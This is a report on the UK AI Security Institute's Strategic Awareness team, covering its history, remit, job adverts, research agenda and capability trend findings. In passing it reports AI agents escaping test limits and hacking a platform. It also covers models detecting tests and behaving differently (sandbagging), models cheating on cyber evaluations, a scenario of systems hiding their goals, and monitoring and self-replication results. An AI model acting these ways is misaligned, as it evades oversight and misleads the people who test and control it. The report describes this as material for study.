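# The Strategic Awareness team of the UK AI Security Institute: its remit and its place in the institute's research

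## The institute and its change of name in February 2025

The Strategic Awareness team is a small group inside the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. The team tracks where the technology is heading and briefs government decision makers. It has published very little about itself, but the institute's history is easier to follow because ministers have had to explain publicly what the institute is for, why they renamed it in February 2025 and, most recently, where in government it belongs.

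### Origins, access and powers

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and gave an initial £100 million. Sunak launched the taskforce's permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, that November at the first global summit on AI safety, which he hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute's founding document is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that the technology secretary at the time, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament. The taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. Policy officials in the department kept two of the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up the country's own AI capabilities.

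Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The department admitted that the term was contested, and also gave the institute responsibility for narrow systems, which perform one specific task, where these had a high potential for harm. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or will do when someone tries to misuse it. Under the department's definition, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions on a model's release. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions; the Strategic Awareness team, in its one published report, uses it as shorthand for AI able to automate most cognitive labour. Transformative AI is AI that would have very large effects on the economy, security and society, whether or not it counts as AGI. The terms AGI and transformative AI do not appear in the 2023 paper.

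Much of the institute's usefulness to government comes from seeing models early. Leading AI companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the department undertook to seek the same for the institute. Beaumont (2025), writing as the institute's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, reported that its technical staff had tested more than 30 advanced models. Staff test some models before release, so officials who have used them know something about what the public, including criminals, will soon have.

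The institute's access to models depends on companies' goodwill. The department stated in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that only legislation could change this. They also describe how fragile the arrangement proved in September 2026, when, according to Politico, the White House asked the frontier laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Earlier that month Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had written to the AI minister about OpenAI agents that escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked the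 model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, redistributed the functions of the department that founded the institute and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records. The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce", a different body from the taskforce of 2023, to drive the government's overall AI strategy. The institute's leadership has also changed. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up that post at the end of September to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).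 By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

The 2023 paper promised to continue the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it needed the money. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a financial year and more than 100 technical staff. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the autumn Budget package then included £120 million for the institute, which is not necessarily an annual sum. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives a larger figure of £500 million, but this covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing, so most of it may not go to the institute.

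### The aim of minimising surprise

In 2023 the department gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Donelan's foreword shows where the idea came from. It describes the release of ChatGPT as a "Sputnik moment", when people were surprised by a technology they had created.

Testing models goes some way towards that aim. The department hoped that evaluations would serve as an "early warning system" for some of the worst risks, and a government that examines a model before release can learn of its abilities before the public does. But evaluations only measure systems that already exist. Reducing surprise also requires better expectations about systems that nobody has built yet.

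Testers might find, three weeks before a developer plans to release a new model, that it can walk a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Ministers could telephone the company, but they would not have time to pass a law, fund a laboratory or train hospital staff. To give them more time, someone has to judge where the trend in earlier results is heading, and state how confident they are, well before any single model fails a test.

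In the founding paper, the department wanted the institute to attend to "any future developments" as well as current capabilities, so that progress at the frontier would not catch the country off guard. That aim needs foresight, but forecasting was not among the three functions the department assigned, which were running evaluations, driving foundational safety research and facilitating the exchange of information. The department also conceded that evaluations might have fundamental limitations and that evaluators could underestimate what a system is able to do. The closest the paper comes to forecasting is a suggestion that evaluations might track whether AI systems can help to create more powerful ones, along with a promise to give government up-to-date information from the frontier. The institute would also house the secretariat for an international report on the state of the science under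 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but that report was meant to summarise existing research.

The institute has since offered such judgements to the prime minister. Its directors wrote to him on 29 November 2026 and published the letter as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they told Burnham that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Such a conclusion requires a view of the trend, in this case AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, and cannot come from testing a single model. Burnham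 quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called for an international agreement.

### The renaming of 14 February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. In a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and one of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also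 work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research arm) and the national security community.

Ten days later Kyle explained the decision to Parliament twice. In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) argued that the change matched public expectations of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". (An open, or open-weight, model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it.) Work on bias would continue elsewhere in the department, through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. Kyle (2025) repeated most of this in a written statement to the Commons, and added that the name better reflected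 "the priorities that they have always focused on".

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth agreed that its focus had been on security "from the start". The 2023 paper supports much of this. The institute's evaluation priorities already included cyber-criminality, biological and chemical science and the acquisition of weapons. The institute also planned to draw on defence and national security expertise, and the paper covered open-source systems. The partnership with the defence laboratory may also have been less new than it sounded, since Kyle's letter uses the present tense to describe the two organisations' scientists collaborating. The criminal misuse team was the only plainly new part of the organisation.

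On bias, though, Kyle's "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed societal impacts as one of four areas for early evaluations, and included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test for. It also proposed that the institute develop techniques for finding bias in training data. The institute's staff may have done little of this work in the fifteen months that followed, in which case Kyle would be right about the institute's practice but not about its original plan. Beaumont's account of the year also conflicts with Kyle's. He wrote that "we've shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which the new name reflected. Most of the existing work probably continued, with crime added and the planned work on bias removed.

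The 2023 paper defined AI security as the protection of AI models and systems from attack, theft and leaks, and stated that both safety and security were in scope. Kyle used "security" more broadly, to mean protecting the country and its citizens from people who misuse AI. That left it unclear whether the term covered risks that involve no malicious user, such as a system that escapes human control. The press release does not mention such risks, but in both the letter and the written statement Kyle cited the international report led by Bengio and its warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended) and control among its research areas. It also listed the influence of AI on people's views and the resilience of society, so excluding bias did not remove all of AI's social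 effects from its research.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to the defence side of the announcement. In its statement, chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. Khlaaf argued that such use is itself a security risk, because frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract the sensitive data on which a model may have been trained. Khlaaf worried that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to these systems being declared safe before they were ready, and called for independent, safety-critical evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

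Part of this criticism goes beyond what the government had announced. The stated purpose of the partnership was to assess the risks of frontier AI, and the institute has said since 2023 that it does not intend to designate any system as safe. The point about independence is harder to answer. The same press release announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, on using AI to improve public services and the economy. A different unit of government negotiated the agreement, but the institute cannot compel companies to give it access, so it has reason to stay on good terms with those it evaluates. Khlaaf's criticism applies to that dependence regardless of the institute's name.

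The government's case was partly economic. It argued that people will not take up AI, and the country will not get the growth it hopes for, unless the state first deals with the most serious dangers. The 2023 paper contains a better argument for specialising. In it, the department observed that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because these depend on very sensitive knowledge. A university cannot easily check a model's answers against classified knowledge of weapons, though it can measure whether the model discriminates between job applicants.

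None of the founding paper, the press release, Kyle's letter, the written statement or Khlaaf's response mentions forecasting, foresight or the Strategic Awareness team. This is weak evidence about whether the team existed in February 2025 or whether the renaming affected its work, because a minister announcing a new name has a reason to list new teams but little reason to list the others. Kyle came closest when he told Onwurah that the institute must attend to the security risks of "tomorrow too", but he did not say who should judge how soon those risks might arrive. Work of that sort did continue under the new name. Beaumont reported that during 2025 the institute ran exercises and briefings, with national security partners and across government, to prepare officials for "plausible futures", and credited them to the institute as a whole.

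## What the Strategic Awareness team is asked to do

The fullest public descriptions of the Strategic Awareness team's job are recruitment adverts. The institute takes adverts down once a vacancy closes, so these survive only as copies on job boards, some of them shortened. Adverts are good evidence of what managers want a team to do, but weaker evidence of what it has done, because they are also meant to attract applicants.

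Two of the adverts from the AI Security Institute (AISI) date from spring 2025. The earliest known copy, which a job board stored on 2 April, advertises for a Research Lead to run the team's research. *Technical Engagement Lead- Strategic Awareness*, from the same month, is for someone to present the findings to senior officials. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* followed in October 2025 and contains the most detailed account of the work. The latest, *Product Lead, Strategic Awareness*, is from March 2026.

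By October the institute had given the team the mission of using technical knowledge of AI trajectories to help government prepare for the "greatest challenges" that transformative AI may bring. An AI trajectory is a possible course of AI capabilities and their effects over the coming years. Four tasks follow from the mission, and the institute listed them in the same words in October and March.

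### The four tasks

The team's first task is to conduct "deep dives", quick, intensive studies of uncertain questions that matter to policy. The AI Security Institute suggested that a new Research Scientist might lead work on capability trends, the labour market or the risk of losing control of AI systems. It also wanted people who knew about scaling laws (the regular relationships between training resources and model performance), the chips and data centres behind AI, how widely AI is used in the real world, and AI development outside the West. The methods it named were literature reviews, expert interviews, surveys, forecasting, and the analysis of data and evaluation results. None of the four adverts lists testing models among the duties, but in the Research Lead advert the institute told applicants that they could draw on its existing capacity for evaluations.

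The institute also wanted researchers who could find good ways to answer "underspecified questions". A minister might ask, for example, whether AI will soon replace accountants. To answer, a researcher has to break this down into smaller questions, such as which tasks accountants spend their time on, how reliably current models do them and how quickly that reliability has been improving. *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues), the one report under the team's name, applies this approach to the automation of cognitive labour in general.

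The second task is to track indicators and warning signals. An indicator is a piece of evidence chosen in advance to show whether AI is following a given trajectory. Choosing it in advance matters because analysts can easily read almost any development, after the event, as confirmation of what they already believed. The institute did not list its indicators in the adverts or explain how a warning signal differs from an indicator. Perhaps the team follows indicators over months but attends to warning signals immediately.

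In spring 2025 the institute used a different term, "scenario-based foresight", and mentioned it alongside the tracking of key developments. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science produced with the institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, shows how such work can lead to indicators. It combines six uncertainties, including how fast capabilities will improve and how well open systems will perform against closed ones, into five contrasting pictures of 2030. In the "Open Frontier" scenario, progress slows but AI still causes significant disruption, and many of the harms are hard to contain with security measures. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading systems conceal their goals from the people running them.

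The Government Office for Science attached no probabilities to these futures. It asked departments to test their plans against each one and to work out what they would need to measure to know which was approaching. These measures are indicators. Policymakers worried about "Open Frontier", for instance, would want to know whether the gap between open and closed models was shrinking. The scenarios illustrate the method, but the foreword credits the institute as a whole, so they do not show that the Strategic Awareness team worked on them.

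The third task is to brief decision makers. According to the adverts, the Technical Engagement Lead would decide what to communicate to whom, and prepare presentations, interactive demonstrations and technical reports for senior people who are not experts. The Product Lead would write rapid briefs on new developments, a regular product drawing together the team's research, and longer pieces on subjects such as open-weight models. The AI Security Institute also expected the Product Lead to make sure the briefs reached their readers, whom it called "customers", and to interview them about how to improve the briefs. Other colleagues would handle oral briefings. Experience of journalism or of writing a successful newsletter counted in an applicant's favour. As a selection test, candidates had to write about a technical AI development from the past week and explain its implications to a senior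 policymaker.

In several of the adverts, the institute asked for staff who would go beyond clear explanation, by making developments "salient" to decision makers and turning scientific results into "compelling narratives". This is understandable, because busy ministers ignore dull briefs. But a forecast with wide error bars makes a poor story, so a writer whose success depends on attracting attention has a reason to leave the error bars out. The interviews with readers could make this worse if the team learned only which briefs people enjoyed. It would be better to check which judgements in old briefs held up, but the adverts do not mention such a check.

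The institute gave the least detail about the fourth task, technical assistance on preparedness and policy development. It presumably means helping officials with plans that depend on assumptions about the technology. For example, a department writing an anti-fraud strategy might ask whether imitating a voice convincingly will still require skill in two years. The team could advise on that assumption, but the department would remain responsible for the strategy.

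### Changes between spring 2025 and March 2026

| | Spring 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Research Lead and Technical Engagement Lead | Research Scientist | Product Lead |
| Stated aim | Preparedness for AGI and other advanced AI systems | Preparedness for the greatest challenges of transformative AI | As in October |
| Main work | Scenario-based foresight, tracking of developments, engagement with decision makers | Deep dives, indicators and warning signals, briefs, policy assistance | The same four tasks, with the post responsible for rapid briefs |
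| Clearance | Developed Vetting | Security Check, with Developed Vetting if required | Security Check |

Civil servants normally need Security Check clearance for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, which is more intrusive, for regular access to top-secret material. In spring 2025 the institute said that only people able to meet the criteria for Developed Vetting could apply, which largely restricted both posts to UK nationals. For the Research Scientist post it asked for at least two years' residence in the UK and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting later. The Product Lead post was open to several other nationalities, including many Commonwealth and EU citizens. The adverts alone don't show why the requirements differed. The team may have come to need less access to top-secret material, or the institute may have reserved Developed Vetting for the most senior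 posts, or it may have found that it was losing too many good applicants.

The change from AGI to transformative AI seems to broaden the subject, because AI could transform the economy or warfare without being able to automate most cognitive labour. But the adverts are worded too loosely for such changes to be strong evidence about the team's work. A second copy of the October advert, the AI Security Institute's *Research scientist- strategic awareness*, shortens the mission to preparedness "for transformative AI" and drops the reference to its greatest challenges. A different advert, from February 2026, uses the institute's old and new names a few paragraphs apart. "Scenario-based foresight" had disappeared from the team's adverts by October, yet the institute helped to produce a set of scenarios published the following June.

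The Product Lead post is firmer evidence of a change than wording alone, because by March 2026 the institute was willing to pay a salary of at least £85,000 for someone to take charge of fast written briefing. However, communication had been part of the team's work since the first adverts, in which the institute described combining technical research with efforts to engage decision makers.

The known descriptions of the team do not show whether the renaming of February 2025 changed its role, because the earliest dates from almost seven weeks afterwards. In the Research Lead advert, AISI wrote of "standing up research" to foresee and track developments, which suggests that the work was at an early stage that spring, though the team itself could have been older.

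The institute was already interested in the long-term course of AI in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year as a research director and later became chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) that a minor part of his technical advice when he started covered broad matters, including timelines and AI trajectories. The adverts show that the institute was recruiting people to prepare government for AGI within weeks of taking a name that emphasised security. The change of name therefore did not end this work, though it may have changed the team's exact duties.

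### An illustration: a new open-weight model

The tasks in the Product Lead advert include fast reports on a new model and its implications for different policy areas. Suppose, for example, a Chinese company publishes the weights of a powerful model on a Monday, and several departments want to know by Thursday whether to worry.

The team would first establish what the model can do. The developer's test scores are available immediately, but developers choose which scores to publish. The team could ask the institute's evaluators for early results and outside experts for their impressions. It would also need to find out what hardware the model requires, because many more people can use a model that runs on one good workstation than one that needs a rack of specialised chips.

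The next step is to compare the model with the best closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed similarly on cyber tasks to closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the new model fits that pattern, officials have already had some months to see such abilities in practice. If it matches a closed model released last month, the usual delay has almost disappeared, which may be the most important point in the brief.

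The implications differ by department. The Home Office needs to know that criminals can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and that no company can cut off their access. Departments that run essential services need to know whether the model makes it easier to find flaws in their software, and how quickly they should install fixes. For the Treasury, a cheap and capable model might speed up adoption by businesses, though economists can learn very little from a release about employment in the next few months, and a good brief would include that caveat. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence may care most about what the model shows about China's position and the effect of chip export restrictions.

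Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so by Thursday the government can no longer prevent the release. The brief may be more useful for planning ahead. If a closed model first shows a worrying cyber ability in January and the lag is four to seven months, an open model would match it between May and August, and departments could set their deadlines by those dates. The team would have to warn them that a lag measured on cyber tasks may not hold for biology or fraud. It would also record the new model against its indicators, so the next brief could start from an updated estimate.

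### The Strategy team and the engagement post

The Strategic Awareness team, which studies where AI is going, is separate from the institute's similarly named Strategy team. According to *Strategy Lead*, a job advert from the institute dated March 2026, the Strategy team had nine people. Its job was to set the institute's direction, help its leaders make good decisions and secure the political support it needed. It also resolved policy questions that stood in the way of research, such as reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, the law against hacking.

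Their audiences overlap, however. The AI Security Institute made the Strategy Lead responsible for all cross-cutting advice to ministers on AI security, including advice on technical and geopolitical trends. A minister might therefore receive a Strategic Awareness judgement through the Strategy team without knowing where it came from. There is good reason to keep the research separate, because a team that has to win political backing for the institute benefits when ministers take AI risks seriously, and would have a conflict of interest if it also had to judge how serious those risks were. Winning that backing is not the job of Strategic Awareness staff, though they still face some of this pressure because they work for the same institute.

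A third advert, the AI Security Institute's *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* from February 2026, does not name a team, so it cannot be used as evidence of what the Strategic Awareness team does. The subject is close to that team's, but the contact with ministers resembles the Strategy team's work. The job is more junior, with a salary of about £40,000 to £49,000. The officer would work with the institute's leaders and No. 10 on a plan to engage ministers and senior officials, find out how transformative AI might affect each department's responsibilities, from health to defence, and prepare the institute's leaders for meetings.

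### Awareness without power

A team that briefs other people but makes no decisions can be criticised because its warnings reduce a danger only if someone else acts on them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which founded the institute, offered a partial answer in 2023, when it argued that governments could develop effective AI policy only if they understood the technology better. On that argument understanding is necessary, but it is not sufficient, because ministers can understand a danger and still do nothing about it.

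Irving writes that he has seen many examples of technical research informing "key policy choices". In his first days at the institute, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024, so that the technical details were right. He also mentions that governments widely took up the institute's results on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Much of the rest, he says, happens out of public view.

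Irving was in a position to know, and confidential advice to ministers would leave little public record. But he was writing partly to recruit his successor and planned to stay on as an adviser, so he had reasons to describe the institute's influence generously. Nobody outside government can check the hidden examples. Neither of the two public ones is about the Strategic Awareness team, and the Mythos case is open to dispute. A writer in The Spectator Australia called the British government's response "tepid", since it amounted to a blog post from the institute and a minister's advice that businesses should improve their cybersecurity and sign up for a warning service. Both accounts can be true, because officials may have read the results closely and then done little in public.

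Warnings can also work without legal power when the recipient can act on them. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. This success in testing transfers only partly to forecasting, because a developer can repair a specific flaw in days, while acting on a warning about the next three years may require new laws, spending or international agreements from people who have other priorities.

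The Strategic Awareness team's ability to give warning also depends on the institute's access to new models. During the dispute over access in September 2026, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Losing access would affect the team less than the evaluators, since it could still read published research, interview experts and follow public releases. But without its colleagues' test results, it would know little more about the newest models than any well-read outsider.

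The directors' letter of November 2026 is the best public case of a warning from the institute reaching someone with power. Burnham asked the institute to publish it and, on the same day, announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair, as the Prime Minister's Office recorded. He also wanted the institute to set out new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. The letter was not the only influence on him, because he had spoken to the heads of AI companies that weekend and was dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. A committee and a set of proposals fall well short of a binding rule, but they are more than the smoke alarm comparison suggests. The institute published the letter in the names of de Zoete and Burnikell and credited no team. However, one of the letter's main subjects is how soon AI might improve itself without human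 involvement, which is the kind of question the institute hires Strategic Awareness staff to study.

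## The 2025 research agenda and the evaluation teams

The institute published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025, about five weeks after the date of the earliest known advert for the Strategic Awareness team. The web version, which also links to a PDF, covers the institute's work in detail but has no section on the team and does not name it. The closest term in it is "state awareness", which the institute uses for one of the ways its research has an effect.

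### The structure of the agenda

The institute prioritises three "routes to impact". The first is state awareness, which means sharing findings with policy decision makers in Britain and allied governments so that they understand the state of frontier AI safety and can choose well-targeted policies. The second is "international protocols", which means turning the institute's findings into best practices and standards and seeking agreement on them among developers and governments. The third is acting as an "independent technical partner to labs", which involves testing companies' most advanced models and telling the companies about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

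Most of the agenda is about research on risks, which the institute divides into six domains:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that are useful in medicine or industry but also to someone making a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, which covers AI that escapes control or does harm without meaningful human oversight
- societal resilience, or how well the country copes as AI spreads through the economy and public life
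- human influence, which includes manipulation and deception.

Two further programmes serve all six domains. Science of Evaluations studies whether the institute's tests are accurate and how much can be concluded from them. Capabilities Post-Training works on getting the best possible performance out of a model, because testers who stop trying too early will underestimate what it can do. The agenda also has a part on solutions, which covers safeguards, control and alignment.

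techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a notice from the technology industry's trade association, presents the agenda against the background of the February renaming and its stronger focus on security. The list of domains helps to settle what "security" meant in practice. Kyle's announcement had left it unclear whether the word covered risks with no malicious user, and the agenda includes several, such as people relying too heavily on AI, or markets becoming unstable because many AI agents are trading with one another.

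The institute was also planning for much more capable systems. Its control researchers wanted methods that would keep working as AI progressed "towards AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and its alignment researchers were also considering systems beyond AGI. No part of the agenda covers when such systems might arrive, though this was one of the main questions the institute was hiring Strategic Awareness staff to study.

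### Possible reasons for the omission

The institute has not explained why the team is missing, so any explanation is an inference. Secrecy may be the reason. AISI warned in the agenda that its work was too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and objectives, and Strategic Awareness staff seem to handle more sensitive material than most evaluators. The team's posts advertised that spring required Developed Vetting. By contrast, AISI asks for only a basic check in *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, an advert that was online in November 2026, though it strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check and warns that some roles need more vetting.

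Secrecy could explain a lack of detail about the team, but not its absence from the agenda. The institute was already naming the team on public job boards, and in the agenda it named dual-use science while withholding everything else about it. The team may have been new, but that does not explain the absence either, because the institute described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025 and still gave it a full section.

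A better explanation is that the team mainly produces briefings. The institute wrote the agenda partly to interest outside researchers and funders in its problems, and a university can help design a cyber test much more easily than it can help brief a minister. In October 2025 the institute told applicants to the team that it wanted people motivated by "direct policy impact" more than by ideas of mainly academic interest.

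The team remained hard to find on AISI's website after the agenda came out. In June 2026, the institute's *About* page still linked to the agenda as its most recent, but did not include Strategic Awareness among its examples of research areas. It listed informing policymakers as work of the whole institute. That month, AISI's publications page used the label "Strategic Awareness" only once, for the team's October 2025 report. This would be expected if the team writes mostly for government, but also if it has too few people to publish much.

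### Strategic, state and situational awareness

The Strategic Awareness team is probably connected to state awareness, an effect that the institute wants all its research to have. AISI's Research Lead advert, *Strategic Awareness*, describes the team's job as keeping "AISI and broader government abreast" of developments at the frontier, which is close to the agenda's description of state awareness. But a cyber evaluator who sends test results to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also contributes to state awareness without belonging to the team.

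The agenda also mentions situational awareness, an AI model's ability to recognise its own circumstances, including that someone is testing it. The institute planned to study models that notice a test and deliberately do badly, a form of "sandbagging".

This matters for forecasting because artificially low scores make progress look slower than it is. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, staff used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. They found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This is limited reassurance, because the monitor could only find what models wrote down. Scores that are too high can also mislead forecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported on its *Blog* that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

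### How the work is divided

A domain team studies what models can do in one field. The agenda's account of cyber misuse shows the usual steps. Researchers work with security agencies to identify attacks that could cause serious harm, decide which abilities a model would need to help with them, and build tests of those abilities. Specialists then question the model at length to find the limit of what it can do, which automated tests often miss. By May 2025 the researchers had more than 80 automated cyber tests.

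The Strategic Awareness team's adverts describe a job that no domain team has, which is to analyse evaluation results alongside other evidence and work out what they imply for the coming years. Suppose the cyber researchers find that models can carry out longer attacks, the autonomy researchers find that models are getting better at buying computing power for themselves, and another group finds that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Each result is manageable by itself, but together they might mean that within a year or two criminals could run attack software that obtains its own computing power and that no company can switch off.

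This division is inferred from the adverts and the agenda, since the institute has not published an account of who does what. It is less clear at the level of particular teams.

One aim of Science of Evaluations in the agenda, for example, was to predict a new model's capabilities before anyone tested it, using facts about the model and past results. It was exploring hierarchical Bayesian modelling, a statistical method that estimates many related quantities at once and uses the data on each to improve the estimates of the others. Suppose testers have time for only five attempts at a difficult biology task, and the model succeeds once, a raw success rate of 20%. If models with similar scores elsewhere succeed at this task half the time, the method moves the estimate towards 50% and gives it a wide margin of error. This work forecasts one model's test scores. A minister deciding whether to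 retrain civil servants needs a different kind of forecast, though forecasts of test scores might well be an input to it.

The overlap with Societal Resilience is greater. That team planned to track how businesses and individuals use AI, model large-scale risks, including threats to economic stability from labour market changes, and tell policymakers about them. The institute also wanted Strategic Awareness researchers who could study adoption and the labour market. Perhaps Societal Resilience uses usage data, interviews and field observation to gather evidence about what is already happening, and Strategic Awareness uses that evidence to look further ahead. But the institute has also published relevant work under other labels. In February 2026 it published, under the heading "Analysis", a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks, run with the government's new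 Future of Work Unit.

Another team, Model Transparency, shares some of Strategic Awareness's methods. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert for that team, mentions literature reviews, expert interviews and turning technical findings into something officials can use. In May 2026 the team published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and how oversight could get worse. The report studies an AI trajectory, but is confined to one question. The institute seems to let specialists look ahead within their own subjects, which is sensible because they know the evidence best. That leaves Strategic Awareness mostly with the questions that cut across subjects, and with getting the answers to decision makers.

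### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the clearest public example of the institute combining results from several teams. It draws on two years of testing, and its main findings include the following:

| Area | Earlier result | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
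| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models |
| Expert time needed to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours for a model released six months later |

On open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates averaged 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. In a more practical experiment, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet.

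Combining the results let the institute ask questions that no single set of tests could answer, such as whether more capable models are also better protected. It found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (an R² of 0.097). Its testers had also broken the safeguards of every system they tried. The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. Officials therefore cannot assume that safeguards will improve just because models become more capable.

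The institute came close to the Strategic Awareness team's subject when it said these trends could plausibly lead to AGI or otherwise transformative AI "in the coming years". It also told readers not to treat the report as a forecast, and gave no probabilities or dates. So the report combines evidence as the team is supposed to, but leaves out the judgement about the future that the team's readers presumably want most.

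It is not clear who led the work on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The PDF lists contributors alphabetically by first name and does not give their teams. The list includes Jonas Sandbrink, an author of the Strategic Awareness team's own report, but also Irving, Leung and dozens of others.

The institute promised regular editions, but its blog had not listed a second one by late October 2026. In the meantime, researchers updated two of the main findings in separate posts about cyber capabilities.

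### The cyber trend

The first update concerned time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. In December 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a stricter standard of 80% success. By that standard, researchers had calculated in February that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Their earlier estimate was eight months by either standard, so the stricter standard does not explain the faster rate.

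The difference compounds quickly. After *t* months, a horizon that doubles every *d* months is 2^(*t*/*d*) times its starting length. The institute put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. After two years, that would grow to about two hours if it doubled every eight months, or about nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. A government planning its cyber defences would want to know which to expect.

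Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted, and the researchers could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. The tests were also becoming too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. To keep results comparable, AISI limited how much text a model could process on each task, so the results understated what the newest models could do. A later post, from mid-2026, reported that raising such limits changes both how capable models seem and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

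Still, the broad finding is fairly robust. Leaving out any one model kept the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Results on simulated company networks also support the finding. In the December report, models rarely got past the first stage of one such network. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed attacks on both networks described in the post, although neither had active defenders.

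The institute said it tracks this rate to help governments prepare, which sounds like the Strategic Awareness team's purpose. But the researchers described their curve as "not a future prediction" and listed the future pace of progress among the things their evidence could not show, although anyone advising ministers has to form a view on it.

### The open-weight gap

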